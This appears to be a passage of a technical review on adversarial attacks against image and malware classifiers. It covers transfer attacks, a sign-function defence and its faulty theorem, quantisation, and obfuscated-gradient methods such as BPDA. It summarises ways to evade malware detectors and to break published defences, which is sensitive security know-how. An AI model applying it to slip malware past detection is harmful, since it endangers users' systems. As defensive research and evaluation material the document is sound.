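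Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN to show that side effects don't make attacks impractical. DREBIN is a linear malware detector that records which permissions, web addresses and other components an Android app contains. They searched harmless apps for code with a feature that would help malware evade detection. They then extracted that code, along with everything it calls and the statements that prepare its arguments, and inserted it into malware. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. Making an evasive app took a few minutes on average.

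In *Q-MALDetect*, El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues (2026) report success rates for feature-space and executable-aware attacks on one malware detector. The detector turns the first 50,176 bytes of a Linux program into a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale picture, then classifies it with a convolutional network followed by a small simulated quantum circuit. By "feature space" they mean the byte values in this picture, so their feature-space attacks resemble ordinary pixel attacks. They don't claim that the altered pictures correspond to working programs. Their executable-aware attacks insert instructions that do nothing, then repair the addresses in the file and check that it is structurally valid.

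| Attack on the undefended detector | What changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | byte values, by up to 0.01 | 42.3% |
| PGD | byte values, by up to 0.01 | 52.3% |
| FGSM followed by PGD | byte values, by up to 0.02 | 78.7% |
| Inserted instructions, chosen at random | a rebuilt file | 32.9% |
| Inserted instructions, chosen by a learned policy | a rebuilt file | 29.8% |

El Maouaki and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of rate directly, so the gap between them doesn't show that a third to a half of the attacks are lost when the file has to work. The rates for rebuilt files leave out any malware that the researchers couldn't rebuild. More importantly, each kind of attack includes changes that the other excludes. For example, inserting instructions shifts all the later bytes, which can change many values by far more than 0.01.

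El Maouaki and colleagues put an autoencoder, a network that compresses the picture and reconstructs it, in front of the detector. It lowered the success rate of the feature-space attacks but raised that of the rebuilt files to 39.7%. Someone who had tested only small changes in byte values would have thought the autoencoder made the detector safer. The evidence is limited because only 100 malware files were available for the attacks, so a difference of seven percentage points is about seven files per run. But the result is consistent with the example of the ball that was too small, in which the head passed the check and a permitted image still fooled it.

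### Adding the same feature change to another network

Even if an edit fools one network, it may do nothing to another network that gives the same answer to every image. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show this with a pair of networks. Network A has the features T(x) and computes its score as w·T(x), where w is a list of weights. Network B stores the same information in different coordinates. Its features are Q⁻¹T(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out:

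(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹T(x)) = w·T(x).

Both networks therefore give an altered image x + δ the same score, so any attack on the input transfers perfectly. But adding the same change r to the activations of both networks changes A's score by w·r and B's by w·(Qr). These are equal for every r only if Qᵀw = w, meaning the change of coordinates leaves the weights unchanged.

In the simplest case, A and B store the same two features in opposite orders. A has the features (2, 1) and uses the first as its score, while B has (1, 2) and uses the second, so both scores are 2. Adding (−3, 0) to the activations of each lowers A's score to −1 but leaves B's at 2, because B's score doesn't use its first feature.

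Gupta and colleagues then ask what happens if Q is a random rotation or reflection in a feature space with H dimensions. The strongest edit of a given ℓ₂ size against A points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to B is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, this share behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/H, and the typical size of a coordinate is about 1/√H. The average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

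√(2/(πH)).

For H = 512, as at the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, this is 3.5%. The sign is as likely to be negative as positive, so the edit pushes B's score the wrong way half the time, and the signed effect averages zero. According to the bound that Gupta and colleagues prove, the chance that more than 20% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below 0.01%.

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers, and optimised it against one, three, five or seven networks at once. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on the remaining networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly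 less well. The activation perturbations worked on the attacked networks but mostly failed on the others, and optimising against more networks didn't improve transfer. Perturbations at the earliest of the four layers sometimes transferred in part, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may be because the networks' features had diverged less by that point.

The comparison probably makes the pixel attacks look stronger than they are. The ℓ∞ limits ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixels run from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit allows changes of about 64 grey levels, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, and the largest allows any image. With a perturbation of that size, an attacker could draw a visible object of the target class, which any good classifier would recognise. This objection applies less to the result for activation edits, since large limits should have made those edits stronger too.

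A more basic limitation of the mathematical model is that it assumes the two networks agree on all inputs, including adversarial ones, which immediately implies perfect transfer. Two networks trained on the same data agree on most ordinary images, but a transfer experiment has to measure whether they also agree on adversarial ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

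### Images that aim at hidden features

Two papers from 2019 seem to contradict this result, because their attacks target hidden features and transfer *better* than ordinary ones.

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) pull an image's features towards those of an image from the target class within an ℓ∞ pixel limit, as Sabour and colleagues did. The newer method, however, takes only ten gradient steps and is meant for black-box use. Inkawhich and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume limited pixel changes can bring the features close enough to the target's.

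The assumption held up well on CIFAR-10. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 0.07, ResNet-50 gave 75.1% of the altered images the intended label, compared with 42.5% for the best of three attacks that follow the classification loss. The 75.1% figure uses the layer that transferred best. This gives little advantage over a real attacker, who could find a good layer by testing on a second network of their own, because layers ranked similarly across victim networks.

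Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, start from an adversarial image x′ that another attack has made. They use its feature change as a guide and look for a new image x″, within the same pixel limit, that maximises

(T(x″) − T(x)) · (T(x′) − T(x)).

This product grows only when the features move further along the guide. The features can move further under the same pixel limit.

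The table shows the accuracy remaining on CIFAR-10 after the attacks, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. The ordinary attacks are iterated FGSM and CW. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) replaced the second half of each attack's steps.

| Network | Iterated FGSM | With ILA | CW | With ILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (surrogate) | 3.3% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| SENet-18 | 44.4% | 27.5% | 85.4% | 41.7% |
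| DenseNet-121 | 45.8% | 27.7% | 84.4% | 41.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.6% | 35.8% | 90.6% | 57.3% |

ILA made the iterated FGSM slightly weaker on the surrogate but much stronger on the other three networks. Shen and colleagues tested their feature-distance attack only on the network it was made for, so their disappointing ImageNet result is weak evidence of how well images from such attacks transfer. *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (2020) cites evidence that larger disturbances in the middle layers are generally associated with better transfer.

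Middle layers worked best for ILA, which Huang and colleagues attribute to two opposing effects. At later layers, the guide from the iterated FGSM came closer to the direction that fools many networks, which they estimated from perturbations that fooled all four of theirs. Close to the output, however, the surrogate's class boundary becomes a plane specific to that surrogate, so following it helps less against other networks. When they instead used the perturbations that fooled all four networks as the guide, transfer improved most at early layers, as expected from the first effect.

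Even with a good guide, the attacker can't extend the feature change as far as they like, because the extended point may lie outside the reachable set. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* that the feature change these attacks produce inevitably deviates from the guide, which can weaken the attack. Their method looks for a good direction and a large change at the same time, rather than fixing the guide in advance.

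These attacks don't conflict with Gupta and colleagues' result, because the victim receives an image and computes its own features from it. In the pair of networks with swapped features, an image that lowers A's first feature by 3 also lowers B's second feature, the one B uses, by 3. More generally, if an image changes A's features by r, it changes B's by Q⁻¹r, and both scores change by w·r. The attacker doesn't need to know Q, because the surrogate's hidden layer is only used to choose the image. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute their success to different networks having similar class directions in feature space. The directions can't be literally similar, since DenseNet-121 has 1,024 features at its last hidden layer and ResNet-50 has 2,048, but the networks only need to respond to the same image changes in corresponding ways.

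In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) edit the surrogate's features directly several times, then search for pixels that reproduce the edited features. They report that the resulting images transfer better than those of earlier feature-level attacks. The edits alone would be useless against a network with different feature coordinates, but the image can be submitted to any network.

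Real networks do not always respond to an attack in corresponding ways. When Inkawhich and colleagues repeated their test on ImageNet, ResNet-50 misclassified 80.6% of the altered images, compared with 47.8% for the best ordinary attack, but gave the intended label to only 2.6%. In Gupta and colleagues' model, both targeted and untargeted attacks on the input would transfer perfectly. The ImageNet networks evidently shared many of the directions that lead out of the correct class, but not the arrangement of the other classes. Pulling the features towards a single target image may also be a poor way to reach a class whose images are widely scattered. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Inkawhich and colleagues later replaced the single image with a model of how each class's features are distributed at several layers.

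## The argument for blocking perturbations between layers

An attacker who can change only the pixels depends on the network's own layers to carry the change to the class scores. Shen and colleagues try to stop it on the way. They insert a blocking function D at the cut, which turns the network into f(D(T(x))), and train the network with D in place. Their argument runs as follows:

- A perturbation starts out small and does harm because it grows as it passes through the layers.
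- A convolutional network has many filters, so its features are redundant and f can do without much of the information in them.
- A function with only a few output values discards information, including small changes.
- A network with such a function between its layers therefore stays accurate on ordinary images and is no longer vulnerable to adversarial ones.

The first version of the paper describes stopping the disturbance from "propagating backwards", which the revision changes to "forward". Both words refer to movement from the early layers towards the output, not to the backward pass of gradients, although D interferes with that too.

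### The sign function and its claimed results

Shen and colleagues want D to have a finite number of output values. They also want it to be piecewise continuous, so that gradient-based training remains possible. Their simplest choice is the sign function, which outputs 1 for activations of zero or more and −1 for negative ones. They found that D works best right after the first convolution. In a more general version, D replaces the activation function in every layer up to the cut.

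If all the activations Sign receives are positive, it outputs 1 everywhere, so no information about the image is left and training fails. Shen and colleagues therefore also define a version with several steps. With thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, for example, D could output −1, 0 or 1.

The table gives the accuracy they report. The networks are LeNet for MNIST, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

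| Images and limit | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, PGD | With D, no attack | With D, FGSM | With D, PGD | With D, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.49% | 58.38% | 97.11% | 97.12% | 95.47% | 97.09% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 88.92% | 45.86% | 89.20% | 89.30% | 89.27% | 89.03% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.03 | 71.98% | 0.03% | 64.53% | 64.43% | 63.72% | 64.38% |

No attack in the table lowers a defended network's accuracy by more than 1.7 percentage points, and in three cases accuracy rises slightly. Shen and colleagues achieved this without adversarial training, which scored 69.43% under PGD in their CIFAR-10 test. Accuracy would be equally stable if D only left the attacks without a usable gradient, so the table alone can't show that D removes perturbations.

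They also moved D through the layers of LeNet and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell as they placed it deeper, both on unaltered images and under attack. They argue that the later layers extract information step by step, so D destroys more useful information there. The drop in accuracy on unaltered images supports this. But a perturbation also has more layers to grow through before it reaches a deeper D, which could account for part of the drop under attack.

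### The theorem does not cover the sign function

The revised paper includes a theorem. Suppose that the layers before the cut are linear, with weight matrices W₁ to Wᵢ, and that D has a Lipschitz constant K. Then

‖D(T(x + δ)) − D(T(x))‖ ≤ K · ‖Wᵢ⋯W₁‖ · ‖δ‖,

where ‖Wᵢ⋯W₁‖ is the largest singular value of the product. The proof takes a few lines. The biases cancel when we subtract T(x) from T(x + δ), which leaves Wᵢ⋯W₁δ, and D can stretch that difference by at most K.

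The theorem is correct, but the sign function has no Lipschitz constant. Shen and colleagues infer that it has one because its output is bounded, but a bounded output can still jump. If an activation goes from −0.001 to 0.001, its sign changes by 2, which is a thousand times the change in the activation. If it goes from −0.000001 to 0.000001, the factor is a million. No constant K is large enough for every such change.

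The version with several steps has the same problem at each threshold. No useful D with a finite number of output values can satisfy the theorem's condition, because a function that takes finitely many values and never jumps has to be constant.

The sign function's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so a perturbation can change each activation by at most 2. On ImageNet, the first convolution of ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 numbers, so the ℓ₂ change after applying sign is at most 2 × √802,816 = 1,792. This limit gives no protection because it allows every sign to flip.

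Shen and colleagues also suggest ‖Wᵢ⋯W₁‖ as a measure of robustness, because the bound vanishes as this norm approaches zero. But with sign, the scale of the weights is irrelevant. Dividing all the weights and biases of the first convolution by 1,000 makes the norm 1,000 times smaller and leaves every sign unchanged. If D is Lipschitz, as sign is not, a smaller norm does shrink the effect of a perturbation, but it equally shrinks the bound on the difference between a cat and a dog, since the theorem holds for any two images.

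Even where it applies, the theorem doesn't distinguish robust networks from vulnerable ones. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so an ordinary first layer satisfies the inequality with K = 1. Some networks have a proven limit on how much they can amplify a change from the pixels to the scores, but that limit has to be small and cover f as well.

### What 0.03 per pixel does to one filter

In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, each filter of the first convolution reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which makes 27 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each number by 0.03. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the others, the activation rises by

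27 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.081,

and the opposite changes lower it by as much. An activation of 0.20 can fall only to 0.119. Its sign stays the same, and D removes the change exactly. An activation of 0.05 can fall to −0.031, and then D outputs −1 instead of 1. Every unit within 0.081 of zero can flip in this way.

The share of units that close to zero depends on the images and the weights. As a rough guide, suppose the pixel values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as they do overall after Shen and colleagues' preprocessing, and vary independently. The activations then have a standard deviation of about 0.52. If they also follow a normal distribution around zero, 12% of them are that close to zero, or about 8,000 of the layer's 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 activations per image.

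Pixels in real images resemble their neighbours, which probably makes filters that detect edges even more vulnerable to small perturbations. The weights of such a filter add up to roughly zero, so its activation over a uniform area, such as a clear sky, stays close to its bias. If the bias is near zero, a tiny change in the input can flip the activation's sign.

The attacker can't flip all 8,000 units at once, because all 64 filters take the same 27 numbers as input at each position, and flipping one unit may require raising a pixel that must be lowered to flip another. But the attacker can choose which units to flip, and will choose those that affect f most.

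In the version with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5, a small perturbation doesn't change the output for activations near zero. Under the same assumptions, the perturbation can push 16% of units across a threshold instead of 12%, but each crossing changes the output by 1 instead of 2. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, each first-layer filter covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights. If each weight had size 0.1, the same perturbation of 0.03 could shift an activation by 0.44.

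This estimate goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) also made it in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, when they proposed an earlier defence with rounded activations. Like Shen and colleagues, they blame the large number of layers for the damage, but the estimate is for a single neuron. Much of the growth can therefore take place in the first convolution, before the perturbation reaches D.

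### When rounding removes a change and when it enlarges it

Sign is an extreme form of rounding, or quantisation, which replaces each number with the nearest of a few permitted values. When rounding to whole numbers, an activation that goes from 2.10 to 2.30 gives 2 both times, so the change is removed. If it goes from 2.45 to 2.55, the output goes from 2 to 3, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 1.

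Which case is more common depends on where the values lie. Suppose they are spread evenly between the thresholds and each rises by 0.1. One value in ten crosses a threshold, so its rounded value jumps by 1, while the other nine round to the same value as before. The average change is still 0.1, but the ℓ₂ distance grows by a factor of 3.2 because it squares each change before adding them up, which gives large changes more weight.

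The same happens with sign. If the activations follow a standard normal distribution and all of them rise by 0.01, only 0.4% of the signs flip, but the ℓ₂ distance between the clean and perturbed activations becomes about 13 times as large after sign is applied. Shen and colleagues show images of the features after the first convolution of ResNet-50 and report that sign filters out the perturbation almost entirely up to ε = 0.06. An image with a few percent of its signs flipped would also look clean, so these images are weak evidence that f receives nothing harmful.

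Rounding filters out perturbations very well if the clean values are far from the thresholds. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) tests classifiers whose inputs are all exactly 0 or 1. Rounding restores the original input after any change smaller than 0.5, whatever method the attacker uses, and accuracy under FGSM stays constant up to that limit, then drops sharply. This is the best case for Shen and colleagues' argument. Images of handwritten digits come close to this case because most of their pixels are black or white. The activations of a convolution on photographs have no such gap around the threshold unless training creates one.

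Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026) show how much the gap matters in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*. Their classifiers convert each pixel to bits by comparing it with one or more thresholds, then look up the resulting patterns in memory. For each image, they count the thresholds within ε of a pixel's value. With pixel values (0.34, 0.74), thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and ε = 0.07, the first pixel can cross only 0.4 and the second only 0.8, so at most two bits can change. If the count is zero, no permitted perturbation changes the input to the lookup. The same count works for D if we replace ε with the largest shift an attacker can cause in each activation, such as 0.081.

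On MNIST with ε = 0.15, 2.9% of pixels can change their code when there is one threshold at 0.5. With six evenly spaced thresholds, every pixel can, because the lowest threshold is at 0.143 and the attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.15. When Coutinho and colleagues transferred an attack from an ordinary neural network, it succeeded 7.4% of the time with one threshold and 39.7% with six. The coarser rounding changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

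However, the protection depends on the kind of limit. Coutinho and colleagues also gave an attacker an ℓ₂ limit of 3, which is enough to move 36 pixels by 0.5 each. The attacker tried moving single pixels across thresholds and kept the changes that helped, using the classifier's scores but no gradients. With one threshold per pixel, the attacker fooled the classifier on 60.2% of the digits it had originally classified correctly. With six thresholds, this rose to 94.8%.

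The position of the thresholds can matter more than their number. One of the classifiers normally sets six thresholds for each pixel, at the values most common for that pixel in the training data. Random changes of 0.1 lowered its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%. With six evenly spaced thresholds, the same changes had no measurable effect. The sign function has only one threshold, but for an edge filter with little bias, that threshold is where the activations are most common.

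### Defensive quantisation

Engineers round activations mainly to save memory and computation, but even before Shen and colleagues' paper, researchers hoped that rounding would also stop attacks. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) found that networks with all weights and activations at ±1 resisted some attacks better than ordinary networks, but warned that gradient masking could make networks appear more resistant than they are. Rakin and colleagues combined rounded activations with adversarial training. They report that on CIFAR-10, one-bit activations raised accuracy under PGD from 48.7% to 72.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.6% to 81.4%.

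In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) measured how rounding changes a perturbation inside a network. They compared the activations of 128 CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial versions after the first convolution of a Wide ResNet, close to where Shen and colleagues put D. Rounding to eight levels reduced the distance between clean and attacked activations when ε was at most about 3 on the 0–255 scale, and increased it when ε was larger. A likely reason for the reduction is that ReLU leaves many activations at or near zero, well below the lowest rounding threshold.

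The scale of Shen and colleagues' ε therefore matters. If their 0.03 refers to pixels between 0 and 1, it equals 7.7 grey levels, a size at which Lin and colleagues found that rounding enlarges a perturbation. If it applies after preprocessing, which divides CIFAR-10 pixels by about 0.2, it equals 1.5 grey levels, a size at which rounding helped. The comparison is approximate because the sign function has two levels, not eight, and a network trained with D may learn different filters.

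Lin and colleagues also found that the perturbation grew from layer to layer in VGG-16, relative to the size of the activations, and grew more when they used fewer bits. So Shen and colleagues are right that perturbations tend to grow with depth. But rounding added to the growth, because each further rounding can enlarge a change that is already large enough to cross rounding thresholds.

Lin and colleagues propose keeping the perturbation small enough for rounding to remove it. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 can together stretch it by a factor of up to 58. To limit this growth, they add a training penalty that pushes the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1. The table shows what the penalty and the rounding contributed on CIFAR-10 against FGSM with ε =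 8/255.

| Wide ResNet | No attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| Five-bit activations | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| One-bit activations | 42.0% | 9.0% |
| Penalty only | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| Penalty and one-bit activations | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Rounding alone made the network less robust, even at five bits, where it didn't reduce clean accuracy. The penalty raised accuracy under attack by 9.8 percentage points, and adding one-bit rounding raised it by another 2.2. The blocking argument therefore holds once something else limits the perturbation's growth, but in this experiment most of the benefit came from the penalty.

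FGSM takes only one step, while PGD takes several. With ε = 8/255, PGD reduced the ordinary network to 1% accuracy and a network with a stronger penalty and one-bit activations to 4%. When Lin and colleagues added adversarial training, the penalty and rounding raised accuracy against PGD from 43% to 50%. On CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, PGD images made on a separate VGG-16 left the ordinary network 64% accurate and the defended one 50%, which contradicts their claim that the method consistently improves black-box robustness.

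The 4% is hard to reconcile with the 89.27% that Shen and colleagues report for the sign function. Lin and colleagues rounded throughout the network instead of once, and they gave the attacker an approximate gradient for the rounding step, so the attack could still propagate gradients back to the pixels.

Later surveys reach different conclusions about plain rounding. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that, without adversarial training, rounding has sometimes improved robustness and sometimes reduced it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) lists amplified adversarial noise as a risk for language models that run in low precision on local devices. It describes the perturbation and the rounding error as reinforcing each other at every layer, but this is too general, because rounding removes any change that doesn't cross a threshold.

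### Redundant features and shared errors

There is good evidence that features are redundant, if that means only that a network can classify from coarse information. The sign function lowered the accuracy of Shen and colleagues' network by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST and did not lower it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 7.5 points, which increased errors by more than a quarter.

In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on networks trained without rounding. They labelled each test image by finding the training images with the most similar signs in the last hidden layer. In large networks, this was about as accurate as the network itself. They also replaced the size of every activation in a ResNet-18 with a random number, while fixing every sign at its value for the clean image. The network still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.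 Networks without ResNet's shortcuts lost 32 to 36 percentage points of accuracy with three common activation functions, but only about 2 with tanh, whose output is symmetrical around zero.

Their other experiment is less encouraging for a defence based on sign. When they kept the sizes and flipped a random 20% of the signs in every hidden layer, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. The network may tolerate more flips at D, because D sits at only one place and the network has trained with it. But sign discards only the sizes, which a ResNet hardly needs, so the flips that lower accuracy still get through.

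Redundancy also doesn't cancel an attack the way it cancels noise. Suppose ten units have identical weights and receive the same patch. Independent errors in the ten units would partly average out, but a perturbation of the pixels shifts all ten by the same amount, so if one flips, they all do. Although f may work without half its features, the attack gives it ten matching false features instead of one.

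Some flips still don't change the network's prediction. *MCEL* (2026), which studies hardware errors in networks with weights and activations of ±1, points out that a flipped input changes a unit's output only if it pushes the unit's sum across its threshold, and that errors in hidden units matter only if they reach the output and change the predicted class. A network with D therefore has a real chance of keeping its prediction after a few random flips, provided that the later layers also round. An attacker, however, looks for flips that do change the prediction. *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) searched for them with gradient-free optimisation and found that changing a small number of pixels was enough to alter a binary network's answer on a full-size MNIST digit. That network rounded at every layer, so rounding at more layers would not by itself have closed the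 gap in Shen and colleagues' argument.

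## How a blocked gradient can pass for a blocked perturbation

D could keep accuracy stable under attack in two ways. It may remove the perturbation before it reaches f, or it may stop the gradient from passing back from f to the pixels. In the second case, the attacks never find a harmful perturbation, so D has nothing to remove.

The sign function stops the gradient if the attacker uses its true derivative. Its output is constant on either side of zero, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The version with several steps is constant between its thresholds, so it stops the gradient too.

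### A one-unit network

The three-pixel unit with weights (1, −2, 1) and bias 0.10 is enough to show the difficulty. For the image x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.80), its activation is 0.10, so D outputs 1. Suppose the image shows a cat, and f gives "cat" the higher score if D outputs 1 and "dog" the higher score if D outputs −1. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels is

∇ₓL = L′ · D′(0.10) · (1, −2, 1),

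where L′ is how fast the loss changes with D's output. L′ may be large, but D′(0.10) is zero, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD can repeat this step a hundred times without leaving its starting point.

Yet with ε = 0.03, the attacker can change the image to (0.17, 0.53, 0.77). The activation is then −0.02, D outputs −1, and the network misclassifies the image as "dog". If f received the activation instead of D's output, FGSM would find this image in one step, because the gradient would be a multiple of (1, −2, 1).

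If the bias is raised to 0.30, the activation of x becomes 0.30. No permitted change can lower the activation by more than 0.12, so the network classifies every permitted image correctly. FGSM and PGD fail here too, so someone who saw only their results could not tell the vulnerable network from the robust one.

About 0.3% of the points within the limit fool the vulnerable network, so a random search would almost certainly find one in a few thousand tries. But this works only because the image has three pixels. In a photograph, random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

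### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied how often this happens in published defences. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and describe three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of a non-differentiable operation or numerical errors. The sign function belongs here.
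- Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one random draw may be useless for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, in which the chain rule multiplies so many factors that the result is close to zero or enormous.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh in part, within the limits that each defence's paper had set. Adversarial training, one of the other two defences, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and they believe it does not obfuscate gradients.

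### A smooth stand-in for the backward pass

Their remedy for shattered gradients is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the forward pass through the real network, including D. In the backward pass, the attacker replaces D's derivative with that of a smooth function that resembles D. (For random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. For very long computations, a change of variables can avoid the unusable gradient.)

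One possible stand-in for the sign function is tanh(5a), where a is the activation. It rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. At a = 0.10 its slope is 3.9, so the gradient in the one-unit network becomes 3.9 · L′ · (1, −2, 1), and FGSM moves the image to (0.17, 0.53, 0.77). The real D then outputs −1, so the attack succeeds against the real network even though it used an approximate gradient. At a = 0.80 the slope is only 0.007. The stand-in therefore concentrates the attack on units near the threshold, which are the only ones a small perturbation can flip.

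An even simpler stand-in is the identity function, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. This substitution is called the straight-through estimator, and engineers also use it to train networks with rounded activations.

BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient. An attacker could also use the smooth function in the forward pass, but the gradient would then be exact for a different network from the one under attack. Athalye and colleagues found that this was many times less effective than BPDA against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

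A stand-in also doesn't remove the jumps in the forward pass, so an attacker may take several steps in the right direction and see no progress until a sign flips. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) handles the two problems separately when testing its own defence, which also has a discontinuous step. It uses BPDA to deal with the misleading gradient and adversarial examples from surrogate models to deal with the jumps. It then adds an attack that uses no gradients and takes the lowest accuracy across all the attacks as the result.

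Some defences withstand such tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran BPDA and other adaptive attacks on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One relied on gradient masking, while two that produced more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy.

### Warning signs, and a case where two were absent

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be masking gradients. The first is that a single-step attack does more damage than an iterated attack, when the iterated attack should do at least as much. The second is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker can always ignore what they know and run the black-box attack. The third is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although the attacker could replace the whole image. The fourth is that random sampling finds adversarial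 examples where the gradient attack found none, and the fifth is that a larger ε does not lead to more successes. They caution that these signs may not cover every case.

In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) describe masking that some of these checks miss. They used the straight-through estimator to train CIFAR-10 networks whose weights and activations are all ±1, then attacked them. The table compares these binary networks with ordinary ones at ε = 8/255.

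| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Corrected PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 94.46% | 7.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary | 87.67% | 40.84% | 8.57% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 93.31% | 11.01% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary | 89.69% | 79.92% | 78.01% | 0.01% |

Under PGD, the binary VGG-16 looked much more robust than an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which kept 48.73% accuracy. But the corrected attack, with the same perturbation limit, fooled the VGG-16 on almost every image.

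The fault was in the last step, the softmax. The gradient that enters the network depends on how far the true class's probability is from 1. If the true class's logit exceeds all the others by 100, the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1, and the gradient is zero. Gupta and Ajanthan multiply all the logits by the same small number before the softmax. With a factor of 0.05, a gap of 100 becomes 5, the probability in a two-class problem becomes 0.993, and the gradient is no longer zero. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the network still predicts the same class.

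*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same kind of zero gradient in ordinary convolutional networks trained on voting data, and also traces it to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Rescaling the logits can't fix a sign function whose derivative is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. A test of D therefore needs a stand-in for the sign function, and may need the rescaling as well.

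Two of the five warning signs were absent in these binary networks. PGD did slightly more damage than FGSM to the binary VGG-16, and its success on the binary ResNet-18 rose with ε, as both should. Gupta and Ajanthan attribute this to the random start, presumably because larger random changes do some damage without any gradient. A black-box test did reveal the masking, because adversarial examples made on an ordinary network did more damage than the white-box attack. Adding more steps to PGD should also have strengthened it, but did not.

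### What each test can show

A transfer attack takes its gradients from another network, so D can't block them. If the attack succeeds, misclassified images exist within the limit, even if white-box attacks found none. If it fails, the surrogate may have been a poor match, like the ordinarily trained copy in Mądry and colleagues' tests. A better surrogate for f(D(T(x))) would be a copy of the whole network trained with tanh in place of sign.

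Gradient-free attacks, such as the Square Attack, try changes to the image and keep those that bring the network closer to an error. They need only the network's outputs, so D can't mask anything from them. But they need many tries and can still miss most of the errors. The Square Attack left the binary ResNet-18 with 21.45% accuracy, although the true figure was at most 0.03%.

Raising ε takes the least work, since it only requires rerunning the same attack. If accuracy stays high when ε is large enough to erase the picture, the attack is broken. Even if accuracy falls, the attack may still miss most of the errors at small ε, as it did with the binary ResNet-18.

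Another check is to inspect the gradient directly, as *DRIFT* (2025) did for its own defence. It measured the size of the gradient at the pixels, then compared the change in loss that the gradient predicted with the actual change after a small step. In the one-unit network with D, the first measurement would reveal the problem, because the gradient is zero. The second could miss it, because a step too short to flip the sign leaves the loss unchanged, just as a zero gradient predicts.

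Each test can fail in its own way, so researchers now often run several together. AutoAttack, a standard set, combines three gradient-based attacks with the Square Attack. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators re-tested more than 50 defended models with it. In all but one, accuracy was lower than previously reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

### Shen and colleagues' results again

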